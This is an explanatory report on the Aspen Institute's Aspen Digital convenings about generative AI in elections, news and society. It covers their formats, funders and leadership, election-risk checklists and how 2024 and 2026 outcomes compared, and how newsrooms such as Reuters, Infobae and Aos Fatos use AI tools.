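# Aspen Digital's convenings on artificial intelligence, media and society

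## What are Aspen Digital's AI convenings, and how do they work?

Aspen Digital is the technology and media program of the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1949 with headquarters in Washington and a campus in Aspen, Colorado. Much of Aspen Digital's work consists of convenings, which are meetings it hosts so that people from different sectors talk to each other. The meetings have no power to bind participants. Since January 2024, Aspen Digital has held a series on AI and elections, another on AI and news, and a retreat on how AI may affect society at large.

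Most of the discussion is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The chatbots among them run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022. Election officials then had to deal with cheap and convincing fakes. Publishers, here including broadcasters and news agencies as well as newspapers, faced products that drew on their reporting and might also replace it.

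### Origins and purpose

In December 2019 the Aspen Institute merged its existing programs on communications, cybersecurity and cities under a single head, Vivian Schiller (Aspen Institute, 2019). One of those programs already ran roundtables on AI. Schiller had been chief executive of NPR, the US public radio network, and had held senior news and digital jobs at NBC News and Twitter.

There is little published information about Aspen Digital's convenings in 2023. The program held the Aspen Cyber Summit, its yearly public conference on security. AI also came up at the parent institute's Ideas Festival, where Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology spoke about the pace of the technology, as Menconi reported in *Ideas Fest speakers focus on blinding advance of AI in society*, but that talk was not an Aspen Digital convening. It is also unclear whether Aspen Digital held a briefing for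 reporters in 2023. It counts its 2024 briefing on election coverage as the third in a "biannual" series, and if the word means every two years, the earlier ones were in 2020 and 2022.

Aspen Digital interviewed experts before holding its first AI meetings. Its *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative*, a post of 5 January 2024, draws on conversations with more than 60 experts in technology, election administration, media, civil society and universities, most of which presumably took place in 2023. Staff concluded that people with the relevant knowledge worked in separate groups, under different incentives, and did not talk to each other enough, and this is the rationale for the convenings. "Our job is to make sure that they're all talking to one another," Schiller said in an interview that the Aspen Institute published.

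The news series has a similar aim. On an early version of its *AI & News* web page, Aspen Digital promised to help people in the industry reach informed approaches "rather than prescribing solutions". Even so, the report on the Hawaii retreat has two lists of recommendations, one of which includes publicly funded and publicly controlled AI infrastructure, and the first news report offers practical suggestions for editors and publishers.

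### Formats

The public forum leaves the fullest record. On 28 March 2024 Aspen Digital and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held and livestreamed an afternoon of panels on AI and elections. According to the Institute of Global Politics' *IGP and Aspen Digital Summit Addresses Threat of AI on Global Elections* (2024), former US secretary of state Hillary Clinton moderated one discussion, and staff from Google's Jigsaw unit, Microsoft and Meta spoke in another. The Aspen Institute posted the video, so anyone can check a quotation. The Cyber Summit works in much the same way on a larger scale.

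In a briefing, information goes mostly from the speakers to the audience. According to Latkowski's *Inaugural A.I. Elections Newsletter* (2024), Aspen Digital presented the risks of AI to about 250 people at the winter conference of the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in many states. It also held a full day of expert sessions for editors, reporters and columnists.

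Roundtables are smaller and closed. *Democracy, AI, and the Future of Civil Rights* (Bolla, Latkowski and Barzinji, 2024) describes one from August 2024, where just over 30 people from technology companies, government, election offices and civil rights groups discussed access to the vote. The news conferences last a day or two, and up to a hundred people attend by invitation. Their programmes have included panels and case studies.

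The retreat differed from the other convenings. For two and a half days in August 2024, a group met at Shangri La, an estate on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, for an exercise in foresight. Participants first picked inventions of the past 75 years, such as home air conditioning and GPS, and traced the indirect social changes that followed, as practice for doing the same with AI. According to Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I.* (2025), the group kept returning to AI's immediate effects and never fully got to the distant ones.

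### From closed meeting to published report

Outsiders learn about the closed meetings from a readout, a published summary of what people said, usually without a full transcript. The meetings in New York, Hawaii and London all followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. For the news series, Aspen Digital has usually hired a rapporteur to write a report that follows the rule.

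The journalist Mathew Ingram took the job of writing up the discussions in 2024, and told readers of the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the institute was paying him for it. *Here Come the Robots* (Ingram, 2024) combines material from the one-day New York conference and the small online discussions that preceded it, and organizes it by audience: the public, newsrooms and publishers. Some participants had agreed to let him quote them.

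*No Turning Back* (Simon, 2025) describes its method more explicitly. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, grouped two days of sessions in London into themes and set them alongside outside research. He did not try to cover every session. Speakers approved some quotations, sometimes after edits for clarity, and Simon and Aspen Digital checked that the others did not reveal their source. Simon also warns readers that this "is not an academic piece of writing".

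Readers of a report made like this cannot tell how many people in the room held a view or whether anyone objected to it. Simon also cautions in a note that executives' reasons for using AI are the ones they give in public, and that they may have others. Anonymity is still useful. In his report, the named executives talk about freeing journalists for better work, while the admissions that restructuring will probably lead to job losses are anonymous.

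Aspen Digital's *Platforms, Publishers & the Future of News* (2026), on the Los Altos meeting, by contrast names more than twenty speakers, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. This makes it much easier to hold people to what they said. But it attributes one of the day's frankest remarks only to "a technology-sector participant", who said that the quality of information is not a high enough priority inside technology companies to be given scarce engineers.

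The reports also differ in how closely their writers were tied to Aspen Digital. Ingram and Simon came from outside. Ryan Merkley of Aspen Digital guided the discussion in Hawaii and was the principal author of its report, and Schiller took part in both. The Los Altos report has no byline, but Aspen Digital credits a consultant, John Hashimoto, with helping to prepare it. The election meetings mostly produced posts, newsletters and checklists instead of long reports. Aspen Digital discloses at the end of its recap of 2024 that generative AI helped with the editing and the headline.

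Reports have come out between about one month (Los Altos) and six months (Hawaii) after a meeting. The delay matters because AI changes quickly, and the Hawaii report concedes that the situation had already changed by the time it was published. Since early 2026, a monthly newsletter, *Signal & Trust*, has given readers earlier access to some of what staff hear at meetings.

| Date | Place | Size | Participants | Report author | Funders |
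|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Miami, alongside a Knight Foundation conference | 100 | Civil society groups, academics, foundations | | Donors to the AI Elections Initiative, including the McGovern, MacArthur and Packard foundations |
| 28 March 2024 | Columbia University, New York | | Public officials, technology executives, academics, journalists | | Donors to the AI Elections Initiative |
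| May 2024 | New York | Nearly 100 | News executives, editors, technology companies | Ingram | Siegel, McGovern, Knight, Omidyar, Ford |
| August 2024 | Oahu, Hawaii | | People from technology, universities, philanthropy and the arts | Ryan Merkley (principal author) | Omidyar (lead), McGovern, Rockefeller, Freedom Together, Knight, Sloan, Mellon; Doris Duke Foundation lent the venue |
| March 2025 | London | About 80 | UK and European media leaders | Simon | Siegel, McGovern |
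| October 2025 | | | Journalism and technology leaders, mainly from Latin America | Sebastián Auyanet Torres | |
| July 2026 | Los Altos, California | | Publishers, technology companies, philanthropy | | Siegel; Packard Foundation hosted |

### Who gets invited

Some of the sharpest criticism of the guest lists comes from the series' own London report, which Simon ends by asking who gets heard in the industry's debate about AI. He writes that small and regional outlets tend to be an afterthought, newsrooms in the Global South even more so, and that freelancers have no voice. He also finds that people at the meeting often invoked trust and transparency but paid little attention to how audiences, especially those without expertise, experience news made with AI. His criticism applies to the wider debate as well as to this meeting of 80 mostly senior people, which is a fair example of it.

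Schiller's foreword to the same report gives a partial answer. She announced that Aspen Digital meant to take the work to other regions, including the Global South, within two years. The meeting behind *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Auyanet Torres, took place seven months after the London one. Meeting in more regions broadens the geography but does less for freelancers and ordinary readers. The speakers Aspen Digital names at Los Altos all hold posts at companies, newsrooms, foundations or other organisations. People left out of a closed meeting also cannot respond to what others say about them there, and even a careful report comes too late to fix that.

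### Who pays

Aspen Digital raises its own money within the Aspen Institute. Siegel Family Endowment, a US foundation, has been the main supporter of the news series, contributing to the 2024 meetings and those in London and Los Altos. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which the institute describes as a $1.5 billion philanthropy for AI and data science for the public good, gave to the 2024 news meetings, the Hawaii retreat and the London meeting. It is also one of eight donors, some of them individuals, whom Aspen Digital thanks for supporting the elections initiative.

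No AI company appears among these named backers, but some have funded Aspen Digital as a whole. Aspen Digital's *Our Funders*, an undated list of donors since 2021, includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM as corporate donors and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a philanthropic donor. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The Aspen Institute (2024) also lists Amazon in its top donor bracket for 2023, $1 million or more, but that list covers the entire institute and does not show which program received the money.

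Aspen Digital's funding raises a concern about its impartiality. Publishers and technology companies have opposing interests over what AI products may take from journalism and what they should pay for it, and some of these companies help fund Aspen Digital, which picks the guests, chairs the discussion and publishes the account. Aspen Digital says it retains "full editorial control" of its work, programs and publications. It also lists some efforts that only foundations pay for, including its Commission on Information Disorder and its cybersecurity groups. The AI meetings are not on that list, although none of their named donors is a company. Corporate gifts to the wider program might still help pay the staff who run them.

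None of this shows that a donor has changed the wording of a report. Donors' influence over the guest list is easier to document. In the clearest case, the foundation Omidyar Network, lead funder of the Hawaii retreat, worked closely with the institute to choose whom to invite. At the November 2026 Cyber Summit, the security company CrowdStrike sponsored the welcome reception and had an executive on a panel about the electricity grid. Such sponsorship is common at conferences, and it does not prove that CrowdStrike paid for the place on the panel.

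### Leadership in late 2026

Both the institute and the program changed leaders in the second half of 2026. The Aspen Institute (2026) announced in June that Ángel Cabrera, president of the Georgia Institute of Technology, would succeed Dan Porterfield as its chief executive in the autumn. Schiller was still executive director of Aspen Digital when she opened the Los Altos meeting in July. By the summit on 18 November, Konstanze Frischen was acting executive director, according to Aspen Digital's *2026 Agenda*. She had until then been the program's managing director and co-leader. Frischen is a former journalist who spent years at Ashoka, an organisation that backs social entrepreneurs.

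Schiller, previously at Aspen Digital, is now chief executive of the McGovern Foundation, according to MIT's undated biography, *Vivian Schiller*. The biography does not say when she moved, but the July meeting and the November agenda suggest that the change at Aspen Digital happened between those dates.

The McGovern Foundation has helped pay for Aspen Digital's AI meetings since 2024, and Vilas Dhar, then its president, spoke at the Los Altos meeting. Schiller, who founded Aspen Digital and led it through all seven meetings in the table, now runs the foundation, so any new grant application from Aspen Digital to McGovern would go to an organization she leads.

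## What did the meetings on elections and society warn of, and what happened?

Aspen Digital launched its AI Elections Initiative on 5 January 2024, in a year when a record four billion people could vote. Later that month, New Hampshire voters got a robocall that used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to tell them to stay at home.

Aspen Digital had drawn a list of nine risks from the interviews with more than 60 experts. One was the poor communication between groups of experts that the convenings were meant to fix. Another was convincing deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they did not. Aspen Digital also expected cheap, large-scale distribution, messages tailored to a neighbourhood or language group, automated harassment of election officials, and malware written with AI's help. Platforms had cut the staff who deal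 with abuse, and new federal law before the election looked unlikely.

The remaining risk was that some voters would believe fakes and others would stop believing authentic material. That disbelief feeds what scholars call the liar's dividend: once people know that fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

An advisory council guided the work. Its chairs were Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Klon Kitchen, a national security analyst; and Kim Wyman, a former secretary of state of Washington State. Aspen Digital lists 33 other members, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and TikTok, along with civil rights leaders and academics. Nobody on the list worked for Meta or X. Of the initiative's eight donors, one sat on the council and three others each had a senior employee on it.

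### The three checklists

In June 2024 the council published a checklist for each of three risks. Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression* (2024) deals with false information about voting that targets a small area. People may stay at home if they are unsure of the rules or afraid of what might happen at the polling place, and AI makes it easy to write messages that sound local. The examples include a text message about a six-hour queue at a named school and a fake local news site that invents an identification rule. Platforms may miss such messages because some of their detection systems flag posts that spread fast, and a rumour that circulates in a hundred versions, each aimed at one neighbourhood, may never trigger them.

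The second checklist, Aspen Digital's *Language-Based Influence Operations* (2024), notes that voters who speak a minority language often have few news sources for checking a claim. Propagandists used to need time and money to translate their messages. AI tools now translate quickly, often with the right slang, so a small operation can join a Vietnamese or Arabic discussion on a messaging app or dub a video that discourages voting.

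Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024) covers fakes of officials and celebrities as well as candidates. In one scenario, a fake recording makes a secretary of state seem to be plotting to change vote totals. Another targets a county official rather than voters. The official gets a phone call in the cloned voice of the state elections director, with instructions to change a procedure.

| | Local voter suppression | Operations in other languages | Deepfaked public figures |
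|---|---|---|---|
| News media and civil society | Warn voters that false messages may be very specific; send them to official sources | Warn smaller language communities; check any machine translation | Prepare the public without asking people to spot fakes themselves |
| Election officials | Publicise rules early; use .gov addresses; have a rapid-response plan | Translate official material; build ties with community leaders | Verify instructions that seem to come from a superior; plan for fakes of election staff |
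| Social media platforms | Give officials a channel for reporting false claims; look for variants of one story | Check that moderation works across languages | Label probable fakes; share warning signs with other platforms |
| Messaging apps | Ban local voter suppression; consider limits on posting rates | Send election notices in the user's main language | Prepare a crisis plan |
| AI companies | Ban such uses; link to official sources; watch for surges of text about polling places | Test that election answers do not differ by language | Refuse requests to alter images of public figures; set up contacts with platforms |

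The advice is specific enough that an outsider could later check whether anyone took it. But none of it is addressed to candidates, parties or campaign consultants, although Aspen Digital later said the checklists offered recommendations for campaigns. The council wrote as if deception would come from "bad actors" outside normal electoral competition. According to Nextgov's *Use AI to fight AI-generated election threats, report recommends* (2024), federal officials were warning at the time that AI would probably worsen existing threats more than create new ones.

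### The Columbia forum and the briefings

The public forum on 28 March 2024 was more alarmed. "Anybody who's not worried is not paying attention," Hillary Clinton said. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later assessment of the evidence on generative AI and elections, quotes her remark as one of the dire predictions of that period. The other speakers included Věra Jourová of the European Commission, the Nobel laureate and journalist Maria Ressa, former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff, Michigan's secretary of state Jocelyn Benson and former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Aspen Digital's *A.I. Election Threat is Significant* (2024) also lists Anna Makanju of OpenAI.

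Clint Watts, head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, said that most of the threats his team followed were videos but that people should worry more about fake audio, which is easier to make and gives the audience fewer clues that it is fake. Viewers know how a public figure walks and talks, so they notice mistakes in a fake video, but they expect a voice on the phone to sound a little off. The two best-known election fakes of the time, the Biden robocall and a recording from Slovakia, were audio.

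David Agranovich, who ran Meta's work against influence operations, wanted the companies that make generative AI to form a coalition and make everything their models produced identifiable as AI-made. He argued for building this in before the harm happened. Such a scheme needs nearly every developer to take part, since a forger can pick a tool that leaves no mark.

Ressa called for abolishing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Schmidt wanted to reform it to make platforms liable for spreading harmful falsehoods.

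On another panel, Ethan Tu, founder of Taiwan AI Labs, said that before Taiwan's presidential election in January his team had seen many short videos that told the same story with different backgrounds and voices, the Institute of Global Politics reported. The council warned platforms about a similar pattern of many variants in June. Chertoff wanted people to learn to tell deepfakes from real footage, but the council's checklist advises against campaigns that rely on this skill, because AI keeps improving and constant suspicion is itself harmful.

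Aspen Digital's February briefing for state election officials included the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. At the August roundtable on marginalised voters, titled "Algorithmic Suppression", participants worked through scenarios that ran past Election Day to the certification of results. Some sessions corrected myths about AI, and others focused on the threats the affected communities saw. Bolla and colleagues concluded that technology leaders needed to deal more directly with those communities.

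### What happened in 2024

In its recap of the year, Aspen Digital wrote that the worst cases had not occurred, at least not at scale. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, also found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The robocall reached up to 20,000 voters. Its maker said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

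The recap also reports three research findings, that half of AI deepfakes are not deceptive, that deceptive content can thrive without AI, and that demand rather than supply drives misinformation. These match, in the same order, the conclusions of Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024 and judged whether each was meant to deceive. They judged that 39 were not. For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a photo editor, and every estimate was a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing outnumbered AI-made fakes seven to one in the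 US election.

Aspen Digital's summary is slightly more optimistic than the original. The 39 harmless-sounding uses of AI include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, as well as deepfakes. Nobody meant to deceive in those cases, but Kapoor and Narayanan say such errors are not benign. They use demand to explain why people accept falsehoods, but they did not measure it in the 78 cases.

The study is also a weak test of two of the three checklists. Its database includes only cases that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing. Text messages to one precinct, or voice notes in a Vietnamese chat group, are the least likely to be noticed. Their cost estimates are also for single items, whereas the council worried about thousands of variants. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but not to distribute. That is persuasive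 for social media, where everyone competes for the same attention, but perhaps less so for robocalls.

They treated the liar's dividend, in which liars dismiss authentic recordings as fake, as a real but separate danger. Counting fakes doesn't measure that harm, so the small number of fakes that year is little evidence for or against the warning.

### The Slovak recording

Aspen Digital went further than the evidence when it wrote in its recap that a fake recording of Michal Šimečka, a pro-European liberal candidate in Slovakia, went viral and cost him the 2023 election. In the clip, he seemed to say he had rigged the election. It appeared two days before the vote, when Slovak law restricts election coverage. A fact-checker for the news agency AFP found that it had reached over 100,000 people on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*,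 and it also spread by chain email.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) call the idea that this swung the election "reductive" in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Šimečka's defeat looked like a sudden reversal because he had led in the exit polls, but he probably led there partly because distrustful supporters of his opponent, Robert Fico, would not talk to pollsters. Pro-Russian outlets had operated in Slovakia for more than a decade. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation.

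De Nadal and Jančárik allow that the recording may have had an effect, noting that prominent politicians shared it and that private channels hide much of its reach. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues, on less evidence, that the recording played a key role by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, but it describes its own analysis as speculative for lack of data. Nobody has shown how many votes the recording affected, so the recap should not have stated the outcome as fact.

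### The 2026 midterms

Aspen Digital does not appear to have revived the initiative for the US midterms of 3 November 2026. When it announced *Data Centers & the Future of Community Compute* (2026), an online event that September, its website listed seven areas of work, none of them on elections. New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics and the Knight-Georgetown Institute filled part of the gap by bringing researchers and policy experts together days before the vote.

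By then AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that the project's October count was 220 ads and $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. These sums are what campaigns spent to promote the ads and don't show how many of the ads were deceptive.

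Some AI campaign videos were clearly meant to damage an opponent with an invented scene. One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Aspen Digital had predicted in its 2024 recap that campaigns would experiment more with AI, but its checklists were poorly suited to what happened because they had no advice for campaigns.

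The ads do not seem to have had much effect on the election results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports heavy Republican losses, and the Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, since a candidate can win and still lose votes to a fake. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

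Foreign operations came closer to what the council had imagined. In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories with real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also tested popular chatbots between February and October 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. Ahmed's title indicates that they were also still producing election fakes, two years after the council asked AI companies for safeguards. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies did open election "war rooms" for the midterms.

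The second checklist identified a problem with voting information that persists. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots and AI search summaries gave correct answers to most questions about when, where and how to vote 92 to 95% of the time, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), a report from the Georgetown meeting. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information on the election, but a political consultants' foundation found in a survey of voters that about 40% had received election details through an AI search summary. These summaries appear whether or not users want them, so errors may reach many more people than the Pew figure suggests.

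Speakers at that meeting also described a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials, which was the first item on Aspen Digital's list in January 2024. There was still no federal law on AI in elections, and most state laws on political deepfakes only required disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). That spring, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose chief executive sat on Aspen Digital's council, was urging platforms to renew their 2024 commitments on election safety.

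### The Hawaii retreat

The retreat that Aspen Digital and Omidyar Network held on Oahu in August 2024 was meant to look much further ahead. A first-order effect is the direct result of a technology, a second-order effect follows from how people respond to it, and a third-order effect follows from the second. Home air conditioning, for example, cooled houses, which made it easier for Americans to move to the hot South, and that migration gave southern states more seats in Congress. Participants practised tracing such effects on older inventions, then worked in large and small groups to build scenarios for AI.

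Aspen Digital sorted the results into five themes. On development, governance and competition, participants worried that a handful of companies had defined what AI is and left everyone else to react. On labor, they described the "Last Masters" problem, in which AI takes over junior tasks, so beginners get no training and there are too few experts a generation later. On education and trust, they imagined AI tutors leading to more homeschooling, which would leave children from different families with fewer shared experiences.

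The fourth theme was democracy, social cohesion and human connection. The group thought AI accelerated disinformation more than it caused it, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan found. It also thought AI companions might deepen loneliness for some people and relieve it for others, such as the elderly. On art and culture, one participant described animators who could produce far more detailed work in the same time, and the group wondered whether artists might jointly own models trained on their work.

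Most of the warnings were about near-term harm. The report explains that many participants arrived tired after years of fighting over earlier technologies, whose damage was still unresolved, and were "still processing today's reality".

The report recommends that readers seek to gain from AI by favouring tools that help workers over tools that replace them, learning how the systems work, pressing for transparency and accountability, and experimenting. To avoid harm, it recommends watching for bias, supporting publicly funded and controlled AI, explaining the technology to the public, building human values into its design, and continuing to hold critical conversations. Few of these recommendations specify who should do what, in sharp contrast to the election checklists. The report says that all of them need more discussion.

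Participants had a low opinion of the technology. They cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study as showing that large language models probably cannot reason, and the report describes the models' answers as merely the most likely response. That view has held up poorly. In July 2025, less than a year after the retreat, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold-medal score. The group's complaint that companies sell products that make glaring errors has held up better, since chatbots still made errors on voting rules.

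### Later public events

Aspen Digital's later events on AI and society were open to a wider audience. The Aspen Institute held *Shared Futures* (2025), a one-day online festival, with the McGovern Foundation on 13 June. Artists, community organisers and business leaders discussed how AI is changing the way people live and create.

The online session of 10 September 2026 took up the Hawaii group's interest in public AI while many American towns were trying to stop data centres. Aspen Digital asked what a good data centre would be, whether one could benefit the environment, and why a community might want one. The speakers included Sasha Luccioni, who researches AI's environmental impact, and Matthew Douglas, broadband manager of the Hoopa Valley Public Utilities District in California. The session covered models ranging from tiny distributed networks to publicly owned utilities.

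Speakers at the Cyber Summit on 18 November 2026 discussed AI mostly as a matter of national security. One panel considered whether the government should designate AI as critical infrastructure, given that it depends on the power grid, data centres and chip supply chains. Anne Neuberger of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Timothy Haugh, a former director of the National Security Agency, discussed investment in AI and quantum computing as a defence against China. Other sessions on the agenda covered the use of AI to protect the electricity grid and the ageing control systems of factories and utilities. Operators may be unable to patch these systems as fast as AI-assisted attackers can move.

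## What did news organisations report about using AI?

Aspen Digital held meetings in New York, London and Buenos Aires between May 2024 and October 2025. At the first, editors mostly discussed what to try. By the third, one publisher had 480 journalists using a system it had built itself. Each meeting drew different people from different regions, which explains some of the change between the three reports.

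### New York: experiment, but set rules first

Charlie Beckett, who runs a journalism think tank at the London School of Economics, said at the 2024 discussions that the short-term job of news organisations was to experiment with AI. Otherwise, he argued, all the new ideas would come from technology companies, which have different incentives. Ingram wrote in CJR that some panellists thought staff would experiment more freely once their editors had decided what was off limits.

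For many participants, the first rule was to tell readers whether, how and why a newsroom had used AI. Another was to keep an editor "in the loop" to check what the software produces before publication. *WIRED* magazine, for example, requires at least one editor to check every story that involves AI. Some outlets had promised never to publish a story written entirely by AI, while others were still testing where labels helped. Ingram adds that newsrooms should find out what informs a tool, just as they would question a source.

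Most of the cases involve work that nobody would have paid people to do. Politico used AI to summarise all state and federal legislation, a job that would have taken hundreds of reporters. Richland Source, a local outlet in Ohio, covered about 10,000 high school games a year with automated reports. It began using them in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so its success is little evidence of what large language models can do. The Finnish public broadcaster Yle built a translation tool to publish news for Ukrainian refugees because it could not easily find Finnish journalists who spoke Ukrainian.

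John Borthwick of Betaworks, a New York technology incubator, said that general news and AI should not mix until AI got better at attributing information. Gina Chua, executive editor of the news site Semafor, asked what the industry was trying to save. "We're not here to save journalists," she said, arguing that the goal was to protect the information the public relies on.

### London: new tools, same work

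Simon concluded in 2025 that AI was "retooling" news organisations without changing what they do. Most of those at the London meeting had moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely for transcription, translation, headlines and summaries. He found many of the examples rather obvious, and some participants admitted this outside the sessions.

Reuters uses a tool called Fact Genie to speed up its news alerts. When a company issues a press release, a language model picks out the main facts and suggests alerts to a journalist, who decides what to send. Alessandra Galloni, the editor-in-chief, said the tool had halved the time between receiving a release and alerting clients. This matters a great deal to a news agency, whose clients pay for speed, but the agency is doing the same job as before. Simon gives no error rate for the tool.

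In 2026 the US broadcaster E.W. Scripps told investors that it would turn its local stations into an "AI-powered broadcast journalism company", according to Aspen Digital. That promise is weak evidence that the stations' journalism has changed.

In London, senior managers were more enthusiastic than their staff, who worried about their jobs, their autonomy, the quality of the journalism and growing dependence on technology companies. Managers had responded with training, joint working groups and new posts such as AI editor. Some managers began with transcription and translation, which at least one called "entry-level drugs". An anonymous news manager said tension over jobs had eased and that journalists at their organisation could work with AI only after rigorous training.

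Simon was not convinced that all this made much difference. He cited a survey by the consultancy FT Strategies in which junior staff were more pessimistic about AI than senior leaders, and suggested this might be because leaders' jobs will be the last that AI threatens.

His complaint that the industry's debate leaves out freelancers, small outlets and the Global South drew on remarks at the meeting. Antonio Zappulla, head of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which trains journalists around the world, said the discussion was taking place "from a very Western perspective". Newsrooms he worked with in Uruguay, Kenya and Tanzania had very different problems, including getting access to the technology at all.

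Neglecting audiences is arguably more serious, because the executives' plans depended on them. Many hoped to win over younger people with personalised news, but Simon found little hard evidence that audiences want it or that it works. Chris Moran of the *Guardian* pointed out that a publisher first needs data about its readers. Many executives also planned to concentrate on original reporting that AI cannot copy, but Simon says nobody has conclusively shown that most people prefer news made by humans, or would pay for it. He partly blames researchers, who have studied newsrooms far more than audiences and publish too slowly for executives to use the results.

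### Buenos Aires: newsrooms build their own

The Latin American newsrooms in Auyanet Torres's report had gone further in building their own systems. Infobae, an Argentine publisher with readers across the region, developed ScribNews, which can perform more than 50 editorial tasks. The tool's 480 users draft headlines and summaries with it and standardise routine work. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, built an assistant for ten set tasks, such as writing video scripts and suggesting headlines. Chequeado aimed to shorten its fact-checking cycle by 20% and set aside 14 hours a month for experiments.

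Other tools dealt with problems that hardly came up in 2024. The broadcaster Todo Noticias connected several AI models through interchangeable modules so that it could replace any model that became outdated. In Mexico, La Silla Rota gave its journalists a chatbot that answers questions about the newsroom's AI policy, including which uses they must disclose. Participants had also found that a popular tool can become expensive, because the AI company's bill rises with use. Some were sending routine jobs to smaller, cheaper models.

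Auyanet Torres also describes what failed. Several teams found that simple rule-based software handled prices, weather and sports scores more accurately and cheaply than a language model. Attempts to train models to write social media posts in a newsroom's voice gave uneven results, and many teams went back to written instructions and an editor's review.

Participants also feared that automating junior work would remove the first step of a journalist's career, a concern similar to the Hawaii group's "Last Masters" problem. Some outlets were hiring young staff who were comfortable with AI to work under experienced editors.

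At a conference in Miami, Infobae's editorial director for AI, Opy Morales, gave two details that the account published three months later leaves out. Journalists had to use the tools, although they could choose when and how, according to the Inter American Press Association's *Infobae Unveils ScribNews, Its Own AI Platform Trained for Journalism* (2025). One tool, called Autonomous, drafted whole articles from sources that a journalist had chosen and loaded the drafts into the publishing system for a final edit. This comes much closer to transforming journalists' work than anything Simon described in London.

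### The Aos Fatos chatbot and its 75%

The Brazilian fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos launched its chatbot, Fátima, in 2019. At first the bot matched keywords in a question to the outlet's archive and sent back a link. In November 2023 Aos Fatos added a language model so the bot could answer in sentences.

Tai Nalon, the executive director, said in Buenos Aires that this change had raised the bot's "perceived usefulness" from 39% to 75%. The figure measures how useful people thought the bot was, and they might have been pleased with confident wrong answers as well as accurate ones. Auyanet Torres does not say who was asked, how many people were asked or when, and in one passage he omits the word "perceived". The increase is plausible because a direct answer takes less effort to use than a link.

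Aos Fatos had an earlier measure that was closer to accuracy. In the bot's first weeks of testing, staff rated 94% of the answers they analysed as adequate. In the other 6%, the bot failed to give an answer that was in the archive. Bruno Fávero, the director of innovation, said there were no factual mistakes, according to Nieman Lab's *This Brazilian fact-checking org uses a ChatGPT-esque bot to answer reader questions* (2024). Aos Fatos was assessing its own bot, but it did explain the categories.

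Fávero also explained how the bot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions. When a user asked, for example, whether Brazil's elections were safe, the software searched the Aos Fatos archive for relevant articles and extracted the most useful paragraphs. It then sent OpenAI's language model a prompt containing the question and those paragraphs. The model wrote an answer based on the paragraphs, and the user received it with a list of sources.

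Auyanet Torres instead describes a language model "trained exclusively" on the outlet's own journalism. Aos Fatos may have changed its design since 2024, but he was more likely describing RAG loosely. Training a capable language model takes far more text than one newsroom can write, and Aos Fatos had about 25 people, according to Horsbrugh in *Aos Fatos using GenAI to surface verified information audiences need*.

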